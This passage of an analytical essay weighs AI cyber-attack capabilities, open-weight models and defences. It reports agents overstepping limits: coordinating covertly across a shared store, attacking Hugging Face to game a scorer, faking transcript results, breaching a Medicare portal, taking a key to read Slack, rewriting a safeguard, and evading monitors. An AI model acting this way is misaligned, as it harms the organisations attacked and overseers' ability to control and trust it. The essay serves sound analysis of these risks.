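The missing alarms matter a great deal in a long attack. If each of 32 steps has an independent 3% chance of triggering an alarm that someone acts on, the attacker gets through unnoticed 38% of the time (0.97³²). At 10% per step, that falls to about 3%. Those odds would discourage a spy who wants one particular company's secrets, but a criminal who doesn't care which company pays could try a thousand companies and expect to get into about 34. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at a range costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.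 At that price, a thousand attempts with a more capable model would cost about $46,000.

Tests support the idea that defenders make a large difference. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) used AI agents as both attackers and defenders. Attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time when unopposed and 0–55% of the time against AI defenders. In a simulated military network, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. A smaller model that an organisation could run on its own computers did as well there, so good defence may not require the most expensive AI. Defenders still need monitoring to detect the activity they have to respond to.

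Agents also seem to be worse at hiding than at breaking in. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that they overlooked the less obvious ways in, got very different results from run to run, and left warning signs when defences were active. Irregular's results show the same weakness in a newer model, Astra. It was much better than Sol at most things, but it succeeded on 52% of tasks that involved evading detection, compared with Sol's 51%. METR had also found in June that agents had trouble with stealth.

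Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security staff, doubts that this will protect many companies. Real networks are full of unrepaired flaws and badly configured equipment, and their security teams get so many alerts that most go unread. The undefended range may be a fair test for such companies. There is therefore good evidence that current defences would fail in badly run networks, but much weaker evidence for well-defended ones.

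### How soon anyone can have the same abilities

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer control who uses it, so how long defenders have to prepare depends on how soon open-weight models can carry out attacks.

In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. On a version of Epoch's index that covers only this field, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

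AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The two estimates are closer than they appear, because AISI counts from one model's release to another's, while Epoch counts back from October. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so by AISI's method it was only four or five months behind. The lag is shortest when a good open model comes out and grows until the next one.

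Some open models are less capable. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart. On ExploitBench, it never gained full control but scored 32% for partial progress.

GLM-5.3 has safeguards, but in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic bypassed them 64–100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with open models, so an outside check is useful. Epoch's researchers provided one when they used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox and met no refusals.

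Attackers can exploit the delay between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only what an attacker could have known when each version of Firefox came out. The model built attacks that could steal files from anyone who visited a web page, and they worked on all six versions from 17 September to 26 October. Each attack took no more than 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing.

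A beginner would pay more, since the researchers spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including failed experiments and a realistic test environment. They spent a similar amount on Chrome and never broke in. Even so, an ability that Anthropic had withheld from the public in April was partly available for download by August.

### Two real attacks

Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* recounts that in November 2025 Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of bypassing the safeguards on its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic said the group used the agent to spy on about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. By its account, AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in for only a handful of decisions in each campaign. Claude also made things up, for instance claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

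Several security researchers doubted that the AI had done so much. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces for other organisations to look for, and that the attackers had relied on ordinary tools that defenders could already detect. Dan Tentler asked why these attackers could get such obedient and competent work out of a model when everyone else struggled to.

AISI's later tests suggest that both sides may have been partly right. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as Anthropic's announcement, got about as far on The Last Ones as GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 of the 32 steps. A model that capable could have done a lot of routine work quickly, but would probably have needed people's help at the difficult points. "80–90% of the work" could therefore be accurate as a count of actions but greatly exaggerate how much of the skill came from the AI.

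A far more costly theft took place on 29 October 2026, when hackers took $6.34 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to the company's account, summarised in Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026), the hackers spent months getting into its systems through fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and Binance's own AI tools. The FBI blamed North Korea. Security experts believe that the country's hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people, according to Constantin's *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026).

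Some commentators took the Binance cryptocurrency theft as proof that AI attackers now existed. Eric Schiffer predicted a wave of AI hacking (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*). Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said AI was making hacking "so much easier" (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*).

Ori Segal, a security executive, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. In Segal's view, the only new thing was that the victim had an AI tool for the hackers to take over, and every other step could have happened without AI. This view fits the known facts better. North Korean hackers were using fake job offers years before agents could do much, and Zhao has an obvious reason to prefer blaming technology over Binance's precautions.

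If Segal is right, the theft is weak evidence of what AI attackers can do, but it shows that a rich company with every reason to protect its money couldn't keep out skilled people. It also adds a problem to RAND's list, because an agent that can read a company's code and use its accounts is effectively another insider, and attackers can try to deceive it as they would an employee.

### Who gains

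Most specialists agree that AI will help both attackers and defenders, but disagree about which it will help more. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, feared that attackers might gain a decisive advantage. An AI attacker can win by being faster, attacking more targets at once, or covering a wider range of skills, even without being more sophisticated than the best human hackers. Ordinary criminals would then have abilities that used to belong to a few experts, and companies would lose the time they have relied on to fix a flaw after learning of it.

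Adkins and colleagues also described how defenders might catch up, though they called all of this speculation. Developers could have AI search new code for flaws before releasing it, and organisations could eventually repair the software they use without waiting for its maker. That would raise questions about who is responsible when an organisation's own repair breaks something.

Mozilla argues that AI will remove a long-standing advantage for attackers, who could spend months looking for a single flaw while defenders had to find all of them. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, the owner of the code can find and fix them first. Carlini and colleagues compare AI with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until something breaks. Fuzzers are now a standard tool of defence, though people once feared they would mostly help attackers. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to benefit defenders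 more in the long run, after a period that may be "tumultuous".

Mozilla's argument depends on the search being almost complete. Suppose a program has 300 flaws, and an attacker's model has a 20% chance of finding each one. If the owner removes 95% of them first, 15 remain, and the attacker still has a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁵). If the owner removes 99%, three remain, and the chance falls to 49%. Defenders can therefore remove most of the flaws without greatly reducing the attacker's chance of finding one.

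Firefox had not reached that point in April. In November, GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 previously unknown flaws in it and suggested fixes. Some may have been in new code, and a better model will find flaws an earlier one missed, but Mozilla's large clean-up clearly left many behind.

Layers of protection make the defender's task easier. If an attack needs a flaw in each of two layers, and the attacker has an independent 49% chance of success with each, the attack works only 24% of the time. Epoch's attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox all needed a second, unpublished flaw in addition to the one revealed by the published fix. Epoch reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it on 27 October, and that repair should make similar attacks harder.

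Finding a flaw before attackers do protects only the people whose computers get the fix. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a fix becomes public at a random point in the week and an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw, the attack is ready before the update five times out of seven. Across all fixes, users are exposed for an average of about 1.8 days. With an update every four weeks, the average would be about 12 days. Real delays are often longer because people put off installing updates.

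Keeping source code secret offers limited protection. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build complete attacks from 8 of 21 patches to Windows, whose code isn't public, and from 8 of 18 recent patches to Firefox. A patch can therefore increase the danger for everyone who hasn't installed it.

People who do this work tend to see repairs as the bottleneck. The software developer jyn thinks AI can find and fix the flaws in the time available, but getting the fixes onto people's machines is the hard part. Developers had fixed so few of the flaws Mythos Preview found by April partly because people had to check each report before passing it on. Mozilla could deal with 423 flaws in a month, but two volunteers maintaining a small program used by thousands of companies probably couldn't.

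Defence involves checking settings as well as repairing code. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several leading models to look for badly chosen settings in a test copy of their own research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, and got better results when people put more effort into guiding the models. The result is useful but modest, and an organisation without security staff would have struggled to repeat it.

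In April, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan predicted that some technologies would be repaired much later than others, which could mean "a few years of constant hacks", according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). In the summer, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months. The partnership also advised using AI throughout cyber defence, which The Guardian's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) endorses.

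Who gains therefore depends on the software. Firefox has a capable owner, several layers of protection and weekly updates, so its users may well end up safer. A hospital scanner or a factory controller may run for twenty years on software that nobody updates, and each improvement in AI makes that software easier to attack.

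## Whether large threats depend on closing the gap

The case for preparing now has two remaining premises. The first is that AI could do very large harm without reaching human-level general competence. The second is that nobody can assume the systems will be loyal to the people running them. If both are right, the date of AGI matters less to a security planner than the forecasts suggest.

### An average professional and an exceptional hacker

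One hypothetical AI system, the generalist, matches an average professional at everything, including judgment and learning on the job, so it is only as good at breaking into computers as an ordinary IT worker. Another, the hacker, breaks into computers better than any person but has poor judgment and learns nothing between tasks. The generalist would count as a minimal AGI under Legg's definition, but the hacker would not.

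To profit from an attack, an attacker has to get in, recognise what is worth taking, stay unnoticed long enough to take it, and turn it into money. The table multiplies the chances of success at each stage, as if the stages were independent. The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that a criminal is about as capable as the generalist.

| Attacker | Gets in | Picks the right thing | Stays unnoticed | Profits from it | Whole attack |
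|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist alone, or criminal without AI | 5% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 1.7% |
| Hacker alone | 90% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Criminal using the hacker | 90% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 31% |

Working alone, the generalist agent does almost ten times as well as the hacking agent, which keeps failing at everything except breaking in. When a criminal uses them, the hacking agent does better than the generalist because the criminal supplies the abilities it lacks. The attack becomes 18 times as likely to succeed.

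The comparison also depends on how many attacks each agent can make. The generalist needs no supervision, so a gang could run a thousand copies and expect about 17 successful attacks. The same gang might have time to direct only ten attacks with the hacker, and would expect three to succeed. But the generalist's victims would nearly all be badly protected, since a network that keeps out one average attacker will probably keep out a thousand identical ones. Running many generalists would therefore mean much more ordinary crime, while the hacker would let people break into banks and power companies they could never have breached before. A state with plenty of skilled staff to direct the hacker would gain the most.

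Destruction requires fewer abilities than theft, because someone who only wants to disable as many machines as possible doesn't need to choose targets carefully or make a profit. Without those two stages, the hacker alone succeeds 18% of the time.

In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Bengio expects that malicious people could use advanced AI to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons before AGI exists. Like Mitre's malicious mentor, such a system needs to be good at only one subject. Making a weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill, so the help matters most to people who already have those.

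In Bengio's worst case, by contrast, an AI copies itself across the internet, wins people over, and eventually uses robotic factories to stop depending on humans. That would take planning, persuasion and practical competence over a long period, which agents now lack. So the premise that AI can cause harm without full generality is sound for attacks that people direct, but much weaker for an AI that takes power by itself.

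### What 1,200 agents did in July

A real case resembles the hacker working alone. In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. The benchmark's designers didn't intend any of the tasks to be impossible, but they estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw.

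OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents discovered how to leave one another messages in a software store they all used. In five days, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the internal model as a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

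The attack on Hugging Face took skill but served no purpose. In a short summary with the same title as the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours, because they had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags. They didn't use it because they had concluded from the benchmark's paper that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail anyone who hadn't used the specified flaw. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to fool it, and broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked.

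Forgetting between tasks turned out to be a poor safeguard, because any agent that can write where another agent can read has a kind of memory. The agent that started the message board was running out of budget, so it passed its findings to a newer agent that was working on the same problem and had more computing power available. The newer agent then handed out hundreds of assignments. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) adds that the group developed its own management rules, though Wijk and colleagues note that coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

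The agents' poor judgment didn't stop the campaign either, although it meant that nobody gained anything. A criminal directing the same agents would have told them to steal something valuable. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of all the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why the runs ended. Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion itself, cut off access the next day.

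That leaves poor stealth as the weakness most likely to end a long campaign, at least where defenders are watching. Other obstacles are getting weaker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards disabled, solved its hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved this network, which had stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in.

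The three investigators of Hugging Face had six days to go through about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. Sol made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and was one of the models under investigation. The counts of agents and messages are probably about right, but the account of the agents' reasons deserves more caution. Wijk and colleagues worry that Sol may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

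### An employee nobody has vetted

A company can protect itself from an agent without first deciding whether the agent has goals of its own. It can treat the agent like a new employee whose background nobody has checked. Such an employee gets only the access the job requires, can't alter the records of what they do, and needs a colleague's approval for anything irreversible.

The comparison fits many of the 2026 cases, in which an agent doing an assigned job used access that nobody had given it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated task in which a user asked Astra to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, the company's chat system. An employee who borrowed a master key and read colleagues' letters to fix a problem in the mailroom would be in trouble even if the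 fix worked.

In a public example from Australia, ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got behind the public part of a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health scheme, after the portal refused it some information. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, compared the barrier to a fence that was not particularly high, and said the concern was that nobody had asked the agent to climb it. The files held totals for health spending, and the government said the agent had reached no personal information. ABC News dates the breach to 18 July, while Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, puts it in June. On either date, the government's own security agencies hadn't noticed the breach when OpenAI reported it at least seven weeks later, on 10 September, in an email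 to a department's general address.

Clearwater Security (2026), a healthcare security consultancy, describes a comparable case at Anthropic. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its past tests and found that three of its models had broken into real organisations. A badly configured test had given the models internet access, and they wrongly treated the organisations as part of a simulation. The employee comparison fits less well here, because few employees could mistake a real company for a training exercise.

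Having a second copy of a model check the first may add little protection. If two employees each have an independent 2% chance of approving a theft, the chance that both approve it is 0.04%. With two copies of one model, the chance could stay close to 2%, because whatever persuades one copy will probably persuade the other. Among 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% joined in. A person or a very different model would give a company a more independent second opinion on an agent's work.

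Records need protection too. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained results that agents had faked by making one command look like another. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. The threat of dismissal or prison also doesn't deter an agent.

Employers do have one big advantage when screening agents. They can test the same agent with thousands of mock temptations before giving it any access, which no job applicant would tolerate.

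### From 48% to none

OpenAI built such a test after the Hugging Face incident. The company took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in nearby equipment that the agent had no permission to attack. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards customers get, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In the system card, Sol's rate is 55.4% when it reasons for as long as it can. Astra's rate is still zero, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately.

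If an agent behaves well in all of *n* independent test attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 perfect attempts, the rate could still be 1%. At that rate, if 30,000 agents each made one attempt, about 300 would fail.

The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the planted flag was easy to recognise as a trap, and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in about half of its runs. An agent that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one. OpenAI says it didn't build training tasks to match this test, though its training does penalise cheating generally. It also accepts that the result doesn't show Astra would respect every limit.

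Results from less artificial settings are more informative:

| What the agent does wrong | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the off-limits target (longest reasoning) | 55.4% | 0% |
| Follows improper instructions left on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Looks for a way round a warning or a refusal of access (longest reasoning) | 64% | 19% |
| Causes harm in simulated office software, despite rules on asking first | 8.0% | 3.0% |
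| Does something in simulated coding work that users would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The improvement is largest where the test most resembles Hugging Face. According to the LessWrong post, this suggests that OpenAI is removing symptoms one at a time. That may be partly right, but the post also says that minor misbehaviour in coding work was as common as before, whereas OpenAI's figures show it fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%. Astra seems better behaved across the board, but still not well behaved enough to trust. At a rate of 0.063%, a company that runs a million tasks would have about 630 serious violations.

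The post also cites less favorable results from outside tests by AISI, in which Astra took malicious actions up to 12% of the time when its instructions left unclear whether it could use the internet. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. It has more control over the reasoning it writes down, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes could. A company that has fewer violations but is less likely to detect each one isn't clearly safer.

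### Bad locks or bad intentions

Each of these incidents has an ordinary explanation. CyberScoop says OpenAI and Hugging Face both relied on a sandbox, a sealed-off area for running untrusted software, with no real checks beyond it. It calls a sandbox a good control but "a terrible last control". The one exit OpenAI permitted from its sandbox had an unpatched flaw, and Hugging Face ran a tool that executes code inside the data people upload. CyberScoop doesn't consider either choice careless, since both made sense until a fast automated system probed them thousands of times. When a benchmark is also full of impossible problems, agents trained to succeed will look for another way to do so. On this reading, companies should repair the barriers and remove the impossible problems.

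A weak barrier explains how the agents got out, but not why they kept trying. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the group learn to cheat. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Marcus is usually scornful of claims about powerful AI, but he writes in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that people "aren't wrong to be concerned".

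The incident doesn't match the classic fear very well, however. Bengio argues that an agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to keep itself running, because it can't achieve the goal once someone turns it off. But at Hugging Face, some agents crashed or ended their own runs to find out how the scorer worked, often after other agents had pressed them to do it for the group. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automated scorer. An overseer should worry less here about an agent that wants to survive than about agents that readily help one another against instructions.

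If bad engineering fully explains why agents overstep, they should stop once companies fix the barriers and give them problems they can solve. If training has produced a general habit, it should also appear in ordinary work, and it does in a mild form. In another of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, a user wanted an urgent change released from code that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard blocked the release, so Astra rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception and tried again. OpenAI attributes most such behaviour to eagerness to finish and a tendency to treat anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed. It has not seen Astra take a harmful action as part of a broader plan.

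This is enough to support the premise that nobody can take loyalty for granted, but it is not evidence that agents are pursuing secret aims from one task to the next.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known sceptical case comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to change the world through the same slow process, with people in control of it.

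Their most important distinction is between ability and power. A very capable system can still lack money, legal authority and access to anything important, and people decide whether to give it these. Before anyone lets an AI run a power station, it will have to prove reliable at many less dangerous jobs, and an AI that exceeds its authority will fail at those first. A thousand copies of the generalist would have very little power if they had no bank accounts and a manager read their reports.

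They also expect adoption to be slow. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Hospitals and airlines will be slower than most, since mistakes there can kill people. Slow adoption gives society time to learn from small failures.

For misuse, they rely on resilience, meaning defences that work whatever tool the attacker has. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email filter can check the sender and the link. Restricting access to powerful models is more fragile because it fails completely as soon as one good model leaks or someone publishes an equivalent.

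Hacking is the hardest case for the distinction between ability and power, because an agent that can break into a computer gains access without anyone's permission, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Slow adoption is also less reassuring here, since a criminal doesn't need a regulator's approval or a redesigned factory. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, removed the agents and carried on, which is how they say ordinary resilience works. That resilience failed in Australia, where nobody noticed until OpenAI sent the email.

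Resilience also depends on being able to recover, and on small failures happening before large ones so that society can learn from them. A company can restore its files from backups and a bank can absorb a fraud, but nobody can recall an engineered virus once it has spread.

### How far Bruce Schneier agrees

In 2023, the security expert Bruce Schneier signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Days later, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had read the statement as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and regretted not paying more attention to the word "extinction".

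This withdraws less than it seems to, though people sometimes cite it as a retraction. Pandemics and nuclear war are among the worst things that could happen short of extinction, so anyone who puts AI beside them accepts that the harm from AI could be very large. Schneier called AI a risk worth taking seriously but not panicking over. He agreed with Narayanan, Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard that runaway AI was some way off and that more urgent harms deserved more weight. He also expected to see new security risks coming long before they arrived.

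His own worry was about machines that act on the physical world and are open to "class breaks", in which one flaw lets an attacker into every device of the same kind. Someone who finds a flaw in a popular smart lock, for example, can get into every house that uses it. Class breaks are a problem for the resilience Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because a backup often has the same flaw as the system it backs up. The hacker in the thought experiment would be good at finding such flaws.

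By 2026, Schneier was treating AI hacking as a present problem. LobsterBlog's *The Bottle Was the Fiction* (2026) summarises his essay on the Hugging Face attack as arguing that nobody can contain AI hacking abilities, that blocking them in models also hampers defenders, and that open-weight models already match the best. The last point is too strong, because open-weight models are still some months behind in cybersecurity, but a lag that short doesn't change the argument much. Although Schneier shares the alarm about attacks, he opposes one of the most popular remedies. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), he wants the US government to make clear that it won't ban models with advanced hacking abilities, because a ban would lead defenders to use Chinese ones.

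### Disagreements that evidence could settle, and others

Some of these disputes are about facts. Researchers could find out whether defenders of well-protected networks notice agents in time by letting agents attack those networks while the defenders are on duty. They could check a large sample of Astra's real work to see whether its restraint extends beyond tests. The sceptics' claim that small failures will give enough warning is also factual, though only a disaster that came without such warning would test it conclusively.

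Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on all the facts. Suppose a government has to choose between restricting the best hacking models and leaving them available while paying for repairs and backups. The losses below are invented figures, in billions of dollars.

| Policy | Loss if defences mostly hold | Loss if they mostly fail |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the models | 30 | 200 |
| Leave them available and pay for repairs | 10 | 500 |

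Restricting the models gives a lower average loss if the chance that defences fail is above about 6%. Someone who puts that chance at 10% and someone who puts it at 3% will choose differently, and better evidence could bring their estimates closer. But two people who both say 3% can still disagree, because one wants to minimise the average loss and leaves the models available, while the other refuses to risk the $500 billion outcome and restricts them.

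Bengio's view is closer to the second person's. He argues for caution "even if we think that the likelihood of catastrophes is small". Narayanan and Kapoor distrust any estimate of such probabilities and prefer policies that make sense whichever view of AI turns out to be right. Schneier would dispute the table itself, because he thinks restrictions hurt defenders and barely slow attackers, so the 200 should be much higher. If he is right, even the most cautious government should leave the models available.

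A company can limit what its agents can access, store their records where the agents can't access them, and have someone monitor the network on weekends without first settling whether large threats depend on closing the gap.
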